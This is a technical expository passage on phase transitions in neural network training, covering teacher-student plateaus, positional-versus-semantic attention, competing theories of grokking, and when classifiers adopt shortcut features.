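The exponential formula is only rough near the end, where growth must slow down, but it explains the shape of the curve. Until then, specialization grows at a steady percentage rate. Halfway along, it has increased tenfold, but the error has fallen by only 1% of its eventual drop. Someone who knew the teacher could plot ln Δ and see a straight line leading to the drop, but the error curve alone gives hardly any warning.

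The plateau's length depends on the starting asymmetry only through its logarithm, so reducing the asymmetry by another factor of ten lengthens the plateau only from 92 to 138. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) studies students with more hidden units than their teachers. It finds that the plateau's length depends on the logarithm of the variance of the initial overlaps and also grows in proportion to the student's width. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* derives training rules that reduce the error as fast as possible at each step. These rules greatly shorten the plateau, apparently by amplifying the small fluctuations that break the symmetry.

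Biehl and colleagues regard the transitions in data and the plateaus in training as counterparts, since both come from the symmetry among hidden units. But the waiting times are very different. Online training uses unlimited fresh examples, which corresponds to a value of b beyond the last column of the earlier table. There the unspecialized valley has become a saddle, a point from which the error slopes down in only a few directions, and the escape time grows with the logarithm of N. A student that reuses a limited set of examples may be in a real valley, where escape takes exponentially long, although the two plateaus can look the same on a graph of the error.

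### Harder targets and successive stages

Exponential escape requires a slope that grows in proportion to the student's overlap with the target. For some targets the slope is much weaker. Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath (2021), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, classified targets by this property. In the simplest case, the teacher's output depends on a single weighted sum of random inputs, and the student has to find the weights. When its overlap m with them is small, the expected loss is approximately

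loss = constant − c m^k

where c is positive. The power k is the **information exponent**. The overlap then grows at a rate proportional to m^(k−1), starting from about 1/√N.

| Information exponent k | Growth rate of the overlap | Examples needed, up to constants and further logarithms | For N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | N | 10⁴ |
| 2 | Proportional to m | N ln N | 9 × 10⁴ |
| 3 | Proportional to m² | N² | 10⁸ |
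| 4 | Proportional to m³ | N³ | 10¹² |

For k = 1 there is no plateau, and for k = 2 it lasts for the logarithmic time derived above. For k ≥ 3 the delay grows as a power of N, because the initial slope is weaker and the student must take smaller steps so that the randomness of single examples does not overwhelm that slope. At k = 3 each effect multiplies the number of examples needed by about √N.

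When a soft committee with S-shaped units learns the average, every student unit gains an overlap of about 1/K with every teacher unit. This overlap turns part of the cubic gain into a quadratic one, so the committee avoids the k = 3 delay it would otherwise face next. The quadratic part is the term Δ²/(8πK) in the free energy above, and it weakens as the committee gets wider.

When a task has several parts of different strength, training can pass several saddles in turn. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli (2013), contains the standard example. Their networks have layers but no nonlinear units, and the task splits into independent patterns that link inputs to outputs. If a pattern has strength s in the data and the network has so far learned an amount u of it, then in a network with one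 hidden layer and suitable starting weights

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The amount learned of a pattern with strength s follows an S-shaped curve and is half complete at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), where u₀ is the starting value. For u₀ = 0.001 and strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the halfway points come at times 1.0, 1.9 and 3.5. The loss falls in three steps, and during each pause the network is near a saddle where it has learned the stronger patterns and almost nothing of the weaker ones.

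This is saddle-to-saddle learning. Aubin and colleagues showed that linear networks have no specialization transition, so these stages can occur without one. Yedi Zhang, Saxe and Peter Latham extended the account in 2025 to convolutional and attention-based networks, where each stage brings more hidden units, filters or attention heads into use. The steps can be predicted from the strengths of the patterns and the starting weights, but in a real task nobody knows the patterns in advance. These delays also do not explain grokking, in which the training error is already low while the network still fails on new inputs.

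### Why depth can turn a gradual change into a jump

*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Liu Ziyin and Masahito Ueda, 2022) uses a different control parameter, the strength of weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights that developers add to the loss. If the penalty is strong enough, the best network has all its weights at zero and ignores its input. Ziyin and Ueda proved that as the penalty weakens, networks with one hidden layer leave this state continuously, while those with more hidden layers leave it abruptly, in a first-order transition.

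A chain with one unit per layer is enough to see why. Let the correct output for an input of 1 be 1, let all L weights in the chain have the same value w, and let γ be the strength of the penalty. The loss is

½(1 − w^L)² + ½γLw².

With one hidden layer, L = 2, and for small w the loss is approximately ½ − (1 − γ)w². Zero weights are the best solution when γ ≥ 1. As γ falls below 1, the best output is w² = 1 − γ, which grows continuously from zero. With two hidden layers, L = 3, and the loss begins ½ + (3/2)γw² − w³. Near w = 0 the penalty term is larger than the w³ term, so zero remains a local minimum for every positive γ. But when γ falls below about 0.397, a nonzero solution has lower loss, and the best output jumps from 0 to 0.5.

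The same arithmetic applies to the committee machine. In both cases the penalty for the new solution grows as the square of its size. If the leading term of the benefit is also quadratic, the new solution can grow gradually from zero, but if it is cubic, the new solution has to appear at a finite size. During training, a quadratic benefit also allows exponential escape from the old solution, while a cubic one makes the start far slower.

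Depth is only one way to raise that power, so the number of layers alone doesn't determine whether a network will jump. Committees with one hidden layer jump as data grow if they have at least three S-shaped units, while the networks with two hidden layers that Barbier and colleagues studied change fairly smoothly when their output weights vary.

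## An attention layer that switches from position to meaning

Today's language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token is represented by a vector of numbers, which an attention layer replaces with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence. The weights in positional attention depend on the tokens' positions, as when every token draws on the one before it. In semantic attention, they depend on what the tokens mean, as when a pronoun draws on the noun it refers to.

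Positional and semantic attention can solve the same task. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning*, trained a small transformer to replace each letter in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so that A, D, D, C becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. They fixed some weights at zero so that attention depended only on positions in one version and only on letters in the other. Both versions got more than 99.8% of the answers right. In the positional version, the attention weights were nearly the same for every sequence, and the next layer did the counting. In the semantic version, identical letters attended to each other. When the researchers let the fixed weights change and continued training, each version kept its mechanism.

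### A teacher that mixes position and meaning

To calculate which mechanism a network prefers, Cui and colleagues turned to a simpler teacher-student model. Its sentences have two words, x₁ and x₂, each a vector of d independent, normally distributed numbers with variance ¼. The teacher replaces each word with a weighted average of the two, using the weights

T = (1 − ω) softmax(h*ᵢ h*ⱼ) + ωA, with h*ᵢ = xᵢ·Q*/√d.

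Here Q* is a random vector of d numbers, and the softmax function turns the scores in each row into positive weights that add up to one. The first part is semantic because the scores depend only on the words. The matrix A is positional because it assigns a weight of 0.6 to the word itself and 0.4 to the other word, whatever the words are. The number ω sets the mix, from purely semantic at 0 to purely positional at 1.

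The student is a single attention layer with one trainable vector Q. Before computing the scores, it adds a fixed positional code u/√d to the first word and subtracts it from the second, where u is a vector of d ones. Its weights are softmax(zᵢ zⱼ), with

z₁ = x₁·Q/√d + m and z₂ = x₂·Q/√d − m, where m = Q·u/d.

Ordinary attention layers compute scores from separate query and key weight matrices. In this student, the vector Q serves as both, so the weights are tied and low-rank. The student cannot copy the teacher exactly, since no choice of Q reproduces the sum of a softmax and a fixed matrix.

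Training minimizes the squared error on the examples plus a small penalty on large weights. The theory again takes the thermodynamic limit, and the data ratio α is now the number of examples divided by the embedding dimension d. Training has no noise, so the free energy has no entropy term and equals the training loss.

### Two overlaps and two minima

Two order parameters show which mechanism the student has learned. The positional overlap is m, defined above, and the semantic overlap is θ = Q·Q*/d (Cui and colleagues include the variance of the words as a constant factor). In this two-word model, their equations for the overlaps reduce to

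m = (m̂₁ − m̂₂)/c and θ = (θ̂₁ + θ̂₂)/(4c).

The quantity m̂ᵢ is α times the average pull that a training example exerts on zᵢ, and θ̂ᵢ measures the part of that pull that varies with the teacher's h*ᵢ. The number c measures how strongly the penalty and the data resist changes in Q. The equations are self-consistent because the pulls depend on m, θ and the length of Q. A computer solves them by starting from a guess and repeating the calculation until the values stop changing.

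Symmetry explains why an overlap can be exactly zero. Reversing the sign of Q* changes none of the teacher's labels, so training does not, on average, push a student with θ = 0 toward either sign of Q*. A similar argument applies to m = 0. Cui and colleagues found two solutions that correspond to minima of the training loss, a positional one (m > 0, θ = 0) and a semantic one (θ > 0, m = 0). They found no solution with a lower loss.

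A rough calculation for unlimited data shows why the student doesn't combine the two. If the scores are small enough to replace the softmax with a straight line, the expected error is, up to a constant and an overall factor,

θ⁴/4 + 4m²θ² + 31m⁴/4 − (0.5 − 0.3ω)θ² − (1.125 + 0.675ω)m².

The last two terms lower the error as each overlap grows, and the fourth powers eventually stop the growth. The term 4m²θ² raises the error when both overlaps are nonzero, because the two contributions interfere when the student multiplies z₁ by z₂. It raises the error by enough that every mixture is worse than the better of the two pure solutions.

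| Positional share ω | Minima with unlimited data (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.44 | Semantic only |
| 0.44 to 0.71 | Both, with the semantic one lower |
| 0.71 to 0.93 | Both, with the positional one lower |
| Above 0.93 | Positional only |

### Where the better mechanism changes

With limited data, the full equations give a threshold α_c for a sizeable range of ω. The positional minimum has the lower training loss below α_c, and the semantic minimum has the lower loss above it. At the threshold, the best solution's positional overlap drops to zero and its semantic overlap jumps from zero, so the transition is first-order. The threshold rises with ω because a weaker semantic signal takes more examples to detect.

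Cui and colleagues checked the predictions at ω = 0.3 with d = 1,000, averaging 24 simulations for each point. The overlaps and errors agreed well with the theory. In further runs at α = 1.5, with d between 10 and 500, the overlaps varied widely in small networks and settled around two distinct pairs of values as d grew. The derivation assumes that a message-passing algorithm converges, so it is not a complete proof. A second derivation, by the replica method, leads to the same equations.

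The error on new inputs drops noticeably when the best solution becomes semantic. To measure how much the semantic mechanism contributes, Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a linear model that multiplies the two words by a trainable 2 × 2 matrix. The linear model can only use position, and in the limit it learns the average of the teacher's weights. At ω = 0.3, it has a lower error than the attention layer throughout the positional phase. The attention layer does better only above a second threshold, which was at or above α_c in every setting they tried.

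A positional attention layer does worse than a positional linear model because the vector Q that picks up the positional code also multiplies the words. With θ = 0, this adds fluctuations to the scores that are unrelated to the teacher's semantic part. In the rough calculation for unlimited data at ω = 0.5, the positional solution has nearly 80% more error than the linear model, and the semantic solution has about a third less. Above ω ≈ 0.56, the attention layer would not beat the linear model even with unlimited data.

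Unlike the earlier models, the attention model can solve the task with either of two well-defined mechanisms. In the perceptron, the poor solution was a large set of mediocre students, and in the committee machine it was a cruder version of the teacher's rule. For the attention model, the theory gives the amount of data at which one mechanism replaces the other as the best solution. Someone who knows the teacher could calculate this threshold before training, at least when the words in the input are statistically independent, as they are here.

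### Which minimum training reaches

The threshold α_c concerns the best solution, which training may not find. In their main simulations, Cui and colleagues started gradient descent at the positional code u to reach the positional minimum. To reach the semantic minimum, they started it at the teacher's weights Q*, which requires knowing the solution in advance. From random starts at α = 2 and d = 100, the training algorithm Adam sometimes reached one minimum and sometimes the other. In larger networks it reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and many runs found neither.

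The error formula above suggests why position has the advantage. A random Q has overlaps of only about 1/√d with both u and Q*, so the quadratic terms dominate at the start of training. The coefficient of m² is larger than that of θ² for every ω, and more than three times as large at ω = 0.3. The positional overlap therefore grows faster at first, even where the semantic solution is better.

*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) derives the training dynamics for a closely related task with a stronger positional part. The student is trained on each example only once, and Q has a fixed length. The theory predicts that a student starting from random weights will reach the semantic minimum if ω is below about 0.64 and the positional minimum if ω is above that. At ω = 0.67 the semantic minimum is still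 the best, but most simulated runs with d = 1,000 ended in the positional one. The few exceptions were due to the finite size of the network. In 64 runs per value of ω, the share that reached the semantic minimum fell near the predicted threshold, more gradually at d = 100.

For some mixes, only the semantic minimum exists, but training still moves toward the positional solution first. It stays in a flat region there for a while before turning toward the semantic minimum. If the run were stopped during this delay, the network would still have a positional mechanism, which more training would have replaced.

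The transition also depends on how the teacher combines its positional and semantic parts. In a variant by Arnaboldi and colleagues, the teacher adds position to the words inside the softmax, as the student does, instead of adding a fixed matrix afterwards. The best solution then moves smoothly from semantic to positional as ω increases.

### Untied, deeper and wider attention

Cui and colleagues found in simulations that the switch still occurs after several changes to the model. It occurs at slightly larger α when the query and key weights are separate or when the words share a common component. Adding a trainable value matrix, which transforms the words before the layer averages them, barely changes the α at which it occurs.

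Stacking layers introduces further thresholds. Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, considered a two-layer teacher with tied, low-rank weights. The best possible student begins to learn the second layer at α ≈ 0.14 and the first only at α ≈ 0.79. Stochastic gradient descent also learned the second layer first during training. But when they trained two attention layers to classify real questions by the kind of answer required, the first layer settled before the second, the reverse of the order in the model.

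Practical attention layers have query and key matrices about as wide as the embedding, so they have on the order of d² weights. In *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to such layers with tied weights and again found sharp transitions, now when the number of examples is proportional to d². *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) analyzes training that uses each example once. With tied weights, the student begins to learn the rule after about d² ln d examples. With untied weights, it either begins to learn on the same scale or stalls, depending on whether a fast early phase of training breaks a symmetry.

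### Copying and specialized heads

The softmax can turn a gradual change into a jump. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studied a layer that learns to copy the previous token. This is the first half of an induction head, a circuit that lets language models continue patterns from earlier in a text. With softmax attention, the layer first attends to all tokens equally, then jumps to copying at about 300 training sequences. The loss shows no sign of the jump beforehand. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, uniform attention appears in a continuous transition and copying then develops gradually.

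In their formula for the softmax case, the jump occurs because the penalty for favouring the previous token rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so a strong preference can be worth its penalty even though a weak one is not. The number of sequences of length L needed for the jump grows roughly as L ln² L. Networks trained with Adam matched the predicted thresholds, and every softmax run reached the best solution, unlike the random starts in the positional-semantic model.

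Transformers usually have several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, derived equations for how heads divide up a task during training, where the task is to find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, studied how the outcome on the same task depends on the amount of data. Specialization is continuous here, and training from random initial weights reaches the predicted best solution. If the informative token carries several hidden features of different strength, the heads pick up the strongest first and each weaker one at a larger α. With a weak penalty on large weights, the heads can also start to differ earlier by fitting chance patterns in the training set, so different attention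 patterns alone do not show that the heads have learned different features.

Catteau and colleagues also connected data thresholds to training time. Both depend on the same instability at the unspecialized starting point, where the expected loss has curvature C along the direction of the strongest feature. When the penalty w on large weights is strong, specialization requires α ≈ w/C. In a single pass through unlimited data without a penalty, starting from very small weights of typical size η, the plateau before specialization lasts about ln(√d/η)/C.

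They then trained BERT-Small, a small language model that learns to fill in hidden words, from scratch on fixed datasets of different sizes. Attention heads that track grammatical relations emerged over a narrow range of dataset sizes, together with abrupt changes in the loss. Results varied most from run to run near this range, as expected close to a continuous transition. Catteau and colleagues have no formula for where the range lies in a real language model.

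## Grokking as a first-order transition

A network can fit its training examples long before it works on new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, named this delayed improvement after finding it in a small transformer trained on tables of arithmetic. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, which involves only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps round after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network was trained on half of the table's entries, with each number represented by an abstract symbol, and tested on the rest. Within 1,000 steps it got nearly all the training entries right. On the other half it improved very little until step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right too. Training accuracy doesn't show the network's late change from memorized answers to a general method, because both give the right answers on the training entries.

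The delay grows quickly as data becomes scarce. On a related task, with 25 to 30% of the table available, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training, although the best-known run did not use it.

### A threshold for single neurons

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculated a transition of this kind in two small models. The first is a teacher-student model with d random inputs x. The teacher has a weight vector B of length 1, and its output is a cubic function of the weighted sum h = B·x:

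y = h − 0.3(h³ − 3h).

The student has N hidden neurons. Each applies an S-shaped function, erf, to its own weighted sum of the inputs, W·x, and the student's output is a sum of the results, weighted by trainable output weights. Training combines gradient descent with weight decay and random noise, and runs until the weights reach equilibrium.

A student with 700 neurons and 150 inputs has more than 100,000 weights. Rubin and colleagues reduce these to one number per neuron in three steps. First, if the network is wide and its output weights are small, the neurons affect each other only through the network's average remaining error, so each one independently follows the same probability distribution. Second, if data is plentiful, that error is a weighted sum of the teacher's linear and cubic parts. Third, the components of a neuron's weight vector W perpendicular to the teacher's vector B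 behave like noise. This leaves the order parameter R = W·B, the neuron's overlap with the teacher.

The probability that a neuron has overlap R is proportional to exp(−d f(R)), so f acts as a free energy for a single neuron. For the weight decay used in the experiments, and up to the threshold, their formula simplifies to

f(R) = R² − (u/π) s (b + 0.3s)², with s = R²/(1 + R²).

The term R² is the penalty for a large overlap, which is rare among the weights that weight decay favours. The second term is the gain from reducing the error, and b is the share of the linear part that the network has not yet learned. The control parameter u, which Rubin and colleagues call the effective interaction, is

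u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of training examples, σ² is the strength of the noise, and σ_a²/N is the variance that each output weight would have without any data. Doubling the data or halving σ² makes u four times as large. Doubling the number of neurons at fixed σ_a² halves it.

The function erf is nearly linear around zero and levels off further out. A neuron with a small overlap can therefore help only with the linear part, most of which the network has already learned. Near the threshold, b is about 0.3, and the gain starts at roughly 0.85R², which is less than the penalty. A neuron with a large overlap also reaches the bend in the curve, which supplies some of the missing cubic part. As in the committee machine, the gain can therefore exceed the penalty only when the overlap is large.

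When u reaches about 30.2, two new valleys at overlaps of roughly +1 and −1 become as deep as the valley at zero. There are two because reversing the signs of both a neuron's input and output weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

### The mixed phase

In the binary perceptron, the whole student jumps at the threshold. Here, only some neurons move at first, because each one that moves to a new valley reduces the error that favoured the move. If all of them moved at once, the new valleys would no longer be the deepest, so just enough move to keep the old and new valleys equally deep. Rubin and colleagues compare this **mixed phase** to vapour under compression, where droplets form until the pressure stops rising and liquid and vapour coexist. As u increases further, more neurons move, until the old valley at zero becomes shallower than the new ones and practically all neurons align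 with the teacher.

The jump thus occurs in individual neurons. The share of neurons that have jumped grows from zero at the threshold, so the network's output changes continuously, with a kink at the threshold and a rapid change beyond it.

To check the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks, each with 150 inputs and 700 neurons, on 3,000 examples, and repeated this at other sizes. The cubic part began to appear at a noise strength σ² of about 0.18 (u = 30.2 for these settings), and the onset was sharper in larger networks. The measured distribution of overlaps agreed well with the theory before the transition, and beyond it some neurons gathered near an overlap of 1. The experiments confirmed the threshold only roughly, because the nearest noise strengths tested were 0.15 and 0.20 (u ≈ 43 and u ≈ 24).

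With the new features, the network needs far less data. A very wide network that keeps its initial features would need about 500,000 examples to learn a cubic function of 150 inputs. The student learned it from 3,000, because learning the easier linear part had already aligned its neurons with the right direction.

The second model learns addition modulo a prime number P, with neurons that square their weighted sums. Any pattern of weights over the numbers 0 to P − 1 is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The symmetry of modular addition separates these frequencies and gives each the same free energy, so the strength of a single wave can serve as the order parameter. For a weak wave of amplitude A, the penalty is proportional to A² and the gain to A⁴. Zero amplitude therefore remains a local minimum of the free energy, so the wave has to appear at a finite amplitude. The table gives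 the predictions for P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, with noise as the control parameter.

| Noise σ² | Neurons, at any one frequency | Remaining error (1 = nothing learned) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.227 | None carries a strong wave | 1 |
| 0.227 to 0.175 | Some carry a strong wave | Falls from 1 to 0.7 |
| Below 0.175 | Practically all carry one | Below 0.7 |

These figures come from solving the equations numerically, not from training networks. Andrey Gromov had earlier found the same waves in trained networks of this type. Rubin and colleagues added an artificial penalty on the sixth power of the wave strengths to make the frequencies separate exactly, but a more natural penalty gave qualitatively similar results.

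### A theory without a clock

The calculation describes networks at equilibrium, after training has run for as long as necessary. It predicts how the final state changes with the amount of data, the noise or the width, but not the training step at which a single run will change. Training time is not a control parameter in the theory, though later work sometimes treats it as one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, describes the two valleys as trading places when "regularization strength or training time increases".

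The theory also leaves out the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. For the cubic teacher, it takes a limit with so much data that training and test error are equal. For modular addition, the network trains on the entire table, so there are no test examples. Before the transition, the network therefore has not learned a feature, but it has not memorized its examples either.

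To address this gap, Rubin and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of three widths on only 600 examples, with a stronger cubic part. As they reduced the width from 2,800 neurons to 700, the two extra valleys appeared and deepened. At 700 neurons, the error on new examples also dropped sharply late in a run of seven million passes through the data. The transition and the delay thus occur in the same networks, but nobody has derived the length of the delay from the free energy.

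A first-order transition could delay learning, because training can get stuck in a metastable state. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this in three-layer linear networks with two features to learn. They started some networks in a state that had only the stronger feature. These networks stayed there for about 5,500 passes through the data before abruptly learning the weaker feature, while networks started with ordinary random weights needed about 10. The logarithm of the escape time grew in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, as physics predicts for a noisy system crossing a barrier.

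The experiment shows that a trap can produce a grokking-like curve. But randomly initialized networks, the usual starting point for grokking, did not fall into the trap, and linear networks of this kind cannot memorize their noisy training examples. Ersoy and Wiesner also cite Zhang and colleagues, who looked for the barrier that the first-order account implies, found none, and proposed a slow, glass-like relaxation instead.

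### Circuit efficiency and ungrokking

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network can contain two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both fit the training data. One memorizes the examples, and the other computes the answer by a general method. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, which is the one that needs smaller weights to give the correct answers equally high scores. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network first memorizes the examples and then gradually comes to rely on the general circuit.

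The memorizing circuit has to store every additional example, so its efficiency falls as the dataset grows, while the general circuit's efficiency stays the same. The two are equal at some critical dataset size. This resembles the crossing of two free energies, with efficiency in place of free energy. Varma and colleagues confirmed both trends on addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, needed larger weights to produce the same scores, and networks that used the general method did not.

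The theory also predicted a reversal, called **ungrokking**. The researchers trained a network on the full table of 12,769 sums until it used the general method, then continued training on a small part of the table. When that part was below the critical size, the network went back to memorizing, and its accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, even though nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted the general method. As predicted, accuracy fell at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay.

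A large binary perceptron keeps the teacher's rule even after most of the examples are removed, whereas these transformers keep the general method only as long as the data supports it.

The sharp fall in accuracy does not by itself establish a first-order transition, because accuracy is so sensitive to the balance between the circuits that a smooth shift in that balance can produce a steep curve. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets slightly above the estimated critical size, and at least six ended with intermediate accuracy, apparently because they contained both circuits at comparable strength.

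Varma and colleagues' account depends on weight decay, but grokking also happens without it. They accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent is inherently biased toward efficient circuits and that weight decay reinforces this bias.

### From fixed to changing features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that needs neither weight decay nor a second valley. A network's features are the quantities its hidden units compute from the input. In "lazy" training, the weights move so little that the features stay effectively the same, and the network fits the data by recombining them. In "rich" training, the features change. Grokking occurs if a network first fits its examples with poorly suited initial features and only later develops better ones.

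In Kumar and colleagues' main example, a two-layer network learns a quadratic function of D inputs. It needs a number of examples proportional to D² if its features stay fixed, but only about D if they change. With a training set between these sizes, the network can fit the training data early but generalizes only after its features have changed. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazier, because tiny changes in the weights can then fit the data. Raising this constant lengthened the delay before generalization, and lowering it removed the delay, even in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition.

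They also gave a counterexample to explanations of grokking based on shrinking weights. A two-layer network trained on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay, grokked while the overall size of its weights increased.

The lazy-to-rich account of Kumar and colleagues overlaps with that of Rubin and colleagues. In both, networks leave a state close to the fixed-feature limit and acquire new features. Kumar and colleagues require only a slow, continuous change in the features, while Rubin and colleagues' first-order theory requires separate valleys. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) connects the lazy-to-rich account with weight decay. In its analysis, training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly toward the rich one while continuing to fit the data.

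### What recent tests rule out

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether grokking is a phase transition. A phase transition sharpens as the system grows, which distinguishes it from a change that is merely steep. They treated the modulus of the addition task as the system's size, using primes from 53 to 397, and the share of the addition table used for training as the control parameter. Their order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal activity is in a few directions. At each setting, they trained the same small transformer from 50 random starts and measured its state late in training.

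The change happened at a training share of around 0.4 for every prime and became sharper as the prime grew. The maximum variation between runs also kept growing with the prime, which strongly favoured a transition over a simple model of smooth change. Whether the transition is first-order remained open. Near a first-order transition, some runs should end in the old state and others in the new one, giving a distribution with two peaks. Bi and colleagues found only one peak, although another statistic hinted at a first-order transition for the two largest primes.

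Results from transformers challenge the lazy-to-rich account. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that Kumar and colleagues adjusted the learning rate whenever they changed the output constant. This adjustment is correct for plain gradient descent on squared error, but with the usual training methods for transformers it changes the size of the training steps. Singh and colleagues found that a larger constant delayed grokking when they made the adjustment, but a smaller one delayed it when they kept the learning rate fixed. Changing the constant therefore does not isolate the effect of laziness in transformers. They also found that features changed throughout training, with no lazy phase followed by a rich one.

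Evidence is mixed on whether grokking depends on weight decay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules on modular addition. Some rules fit the training set but never generalize, and these leave more weight in directions that don't affect the training answers, where weight decay would normally remove it. The amount of this leftover weight separated success from failure in all nine configurations. But *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which generalization can be delayed without weight decay. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking also occurs in ridge regression, a linear method with fixed features, so it doesn't require features to change. Delayed generalization probably has several causes, and a late jump in test accuracy is not enough to identify a first-order transition.

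The timing of the jump is also hard to predict. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five runs of the same network differed only in their random seed, so an equilibrium threshold would be the same for all five. Four grokked, at steps ranging from 22,000 to 212,000, and the fifth did not grok within the allotted time.

Learning times have predicted, with some success, which networks will grok. Song (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long small transformers of different sizes took to learn modular arithmetic and how long they took to memorize random labels of equivalent complexity. The model size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which grokking became consistent. Song extrapolated the two trends and predicted that on some datasets no model of any size would grok consistently. Experiments with larger primes supported this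 prediction.

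## Shortcut or intended rule: thresholds in spurious correlation

Training data often contain a **shortcut**, a feature that predicts the label there but may not predict it elsewhere. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case by selecting real chest X-rays so that all the enlarged hearts came from one X-ray projection and all the healthy ones from another. A network trained on these images reached 97.9% accuracy on further images selected the same way, but only about 40% when the researchers swapped the projections. Every label was correct, and the training loss fell normally.

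A classifier that learns a shortcut is roughly like an agent that learns a proxy goal. Some models with one intended feature and one shortcut are simple enough that we can calculate exactly when training ends in the shortcut and whether more data would change the outcome.

### A shortcut that scores better

The simplest such model comes from Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network sees only two inputs, which are also +1 or −1. The intended feature Z has correlation γ with the label, and the shortcut S has correlation ρ. They therefore agree with the label in shares

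(1 + γ)/2 and (1 + ρ)/2

of all cases, and their errors are independent. The data may come from several sources, such as different hospitals. The correlation γ is the same in all of them, while ρ can vary, and training depends only on its average.

The classifier outputs the sign of w₁Z + w₂S. If both weights are positive, it outputs the features' shared sign when they agree and otherwise follows the feature with the larger weight. Li proved that training with the logistic loss (a standard loss for classifiers) and a penalty on large weights makes w₂ larger than w₁ exactly when the average ρ exceeds γ. The strength of the penalty does not affect this threshold.

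Suppose γ = 0.80 and ρ = 0.85. The intended feature is right in 90% of training examples and the shortcut in 92.5%. They disagree in 16% of examples, and in those the shortcut is right about 58% of the time. No classifier can therefore do better on this training distribution than one that follows the shortcut.

The classifier's answers switch abruptly, but its weights change smoothly. The training objective has a single minimum for every ρ, so there is no metastable state. The two weights cross at ρ = γ, and the answers then flip on every example where the features disagree. If ρ rises from 0.79 to 0.81, training accuracy goes from 90% to 90.5%, but accuracy on new data where the shortcut's correlation is −0.5 falls from 90% to 25%.

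Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, had found a similar condition for networks that learn their own features from noisy inputs. Roughly, ordinary training is guaranteed to learn the intended features well only if they are less noisy than the shortcut.

### Choosing the shortcut and failing because of it

A classifier that follows the shortcut can still be accurate on new data. Its accuracy depends on ρ_test, the shortcut's correlation in that data, which cannot be determined from the training set. The table continues the example with γ = 0.80 and a training correlation of 0.85.

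| ρ_test | Accuracy of the shortcut | Accuracy of the intended rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 92.5% | 90% | The shortcut is better |
| 0.40 | 70% | 90% | Worse than the intended rule |
| −0.50 | 25% | 90% | Worse than chance |

The shortcut does worse than the intended rule if ρ_test is below γ, and worse than chance if ρ_test is negative. Li illustrated this in simulations with γ = 0.55 and a training correlation of 0.80. The same trained classifiers did well on new data with ρ_test = 0.70, where the shortcut beats the intended rule, and failed on data with ρ_test = −0.30.

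A network can also give the shortcut some weight without following it. Li proved that when the intended feature is always right (γ = 1) and the shortcut is only sometimes right, training still gives the shortcut a positive weight, but a smaller one than the intended feature's. The classifier then makes no errors on any data source, although it is less confident where the shortcut is wrong. A network's response to a shortcut therefore doesn't by itself show that the network has adopted the shortcut as its rule, or that it will fail.

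### A shortcut that is faster to learn

A shortcut can also dominate when the intended rule scores better, because training may find the shortcut first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and d inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two inputs, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The third input is a shortcut that matches the label except in a minority share κ of examples. The XOR rule is always right, so it scores better than the shortcut whenever κ is above zero.

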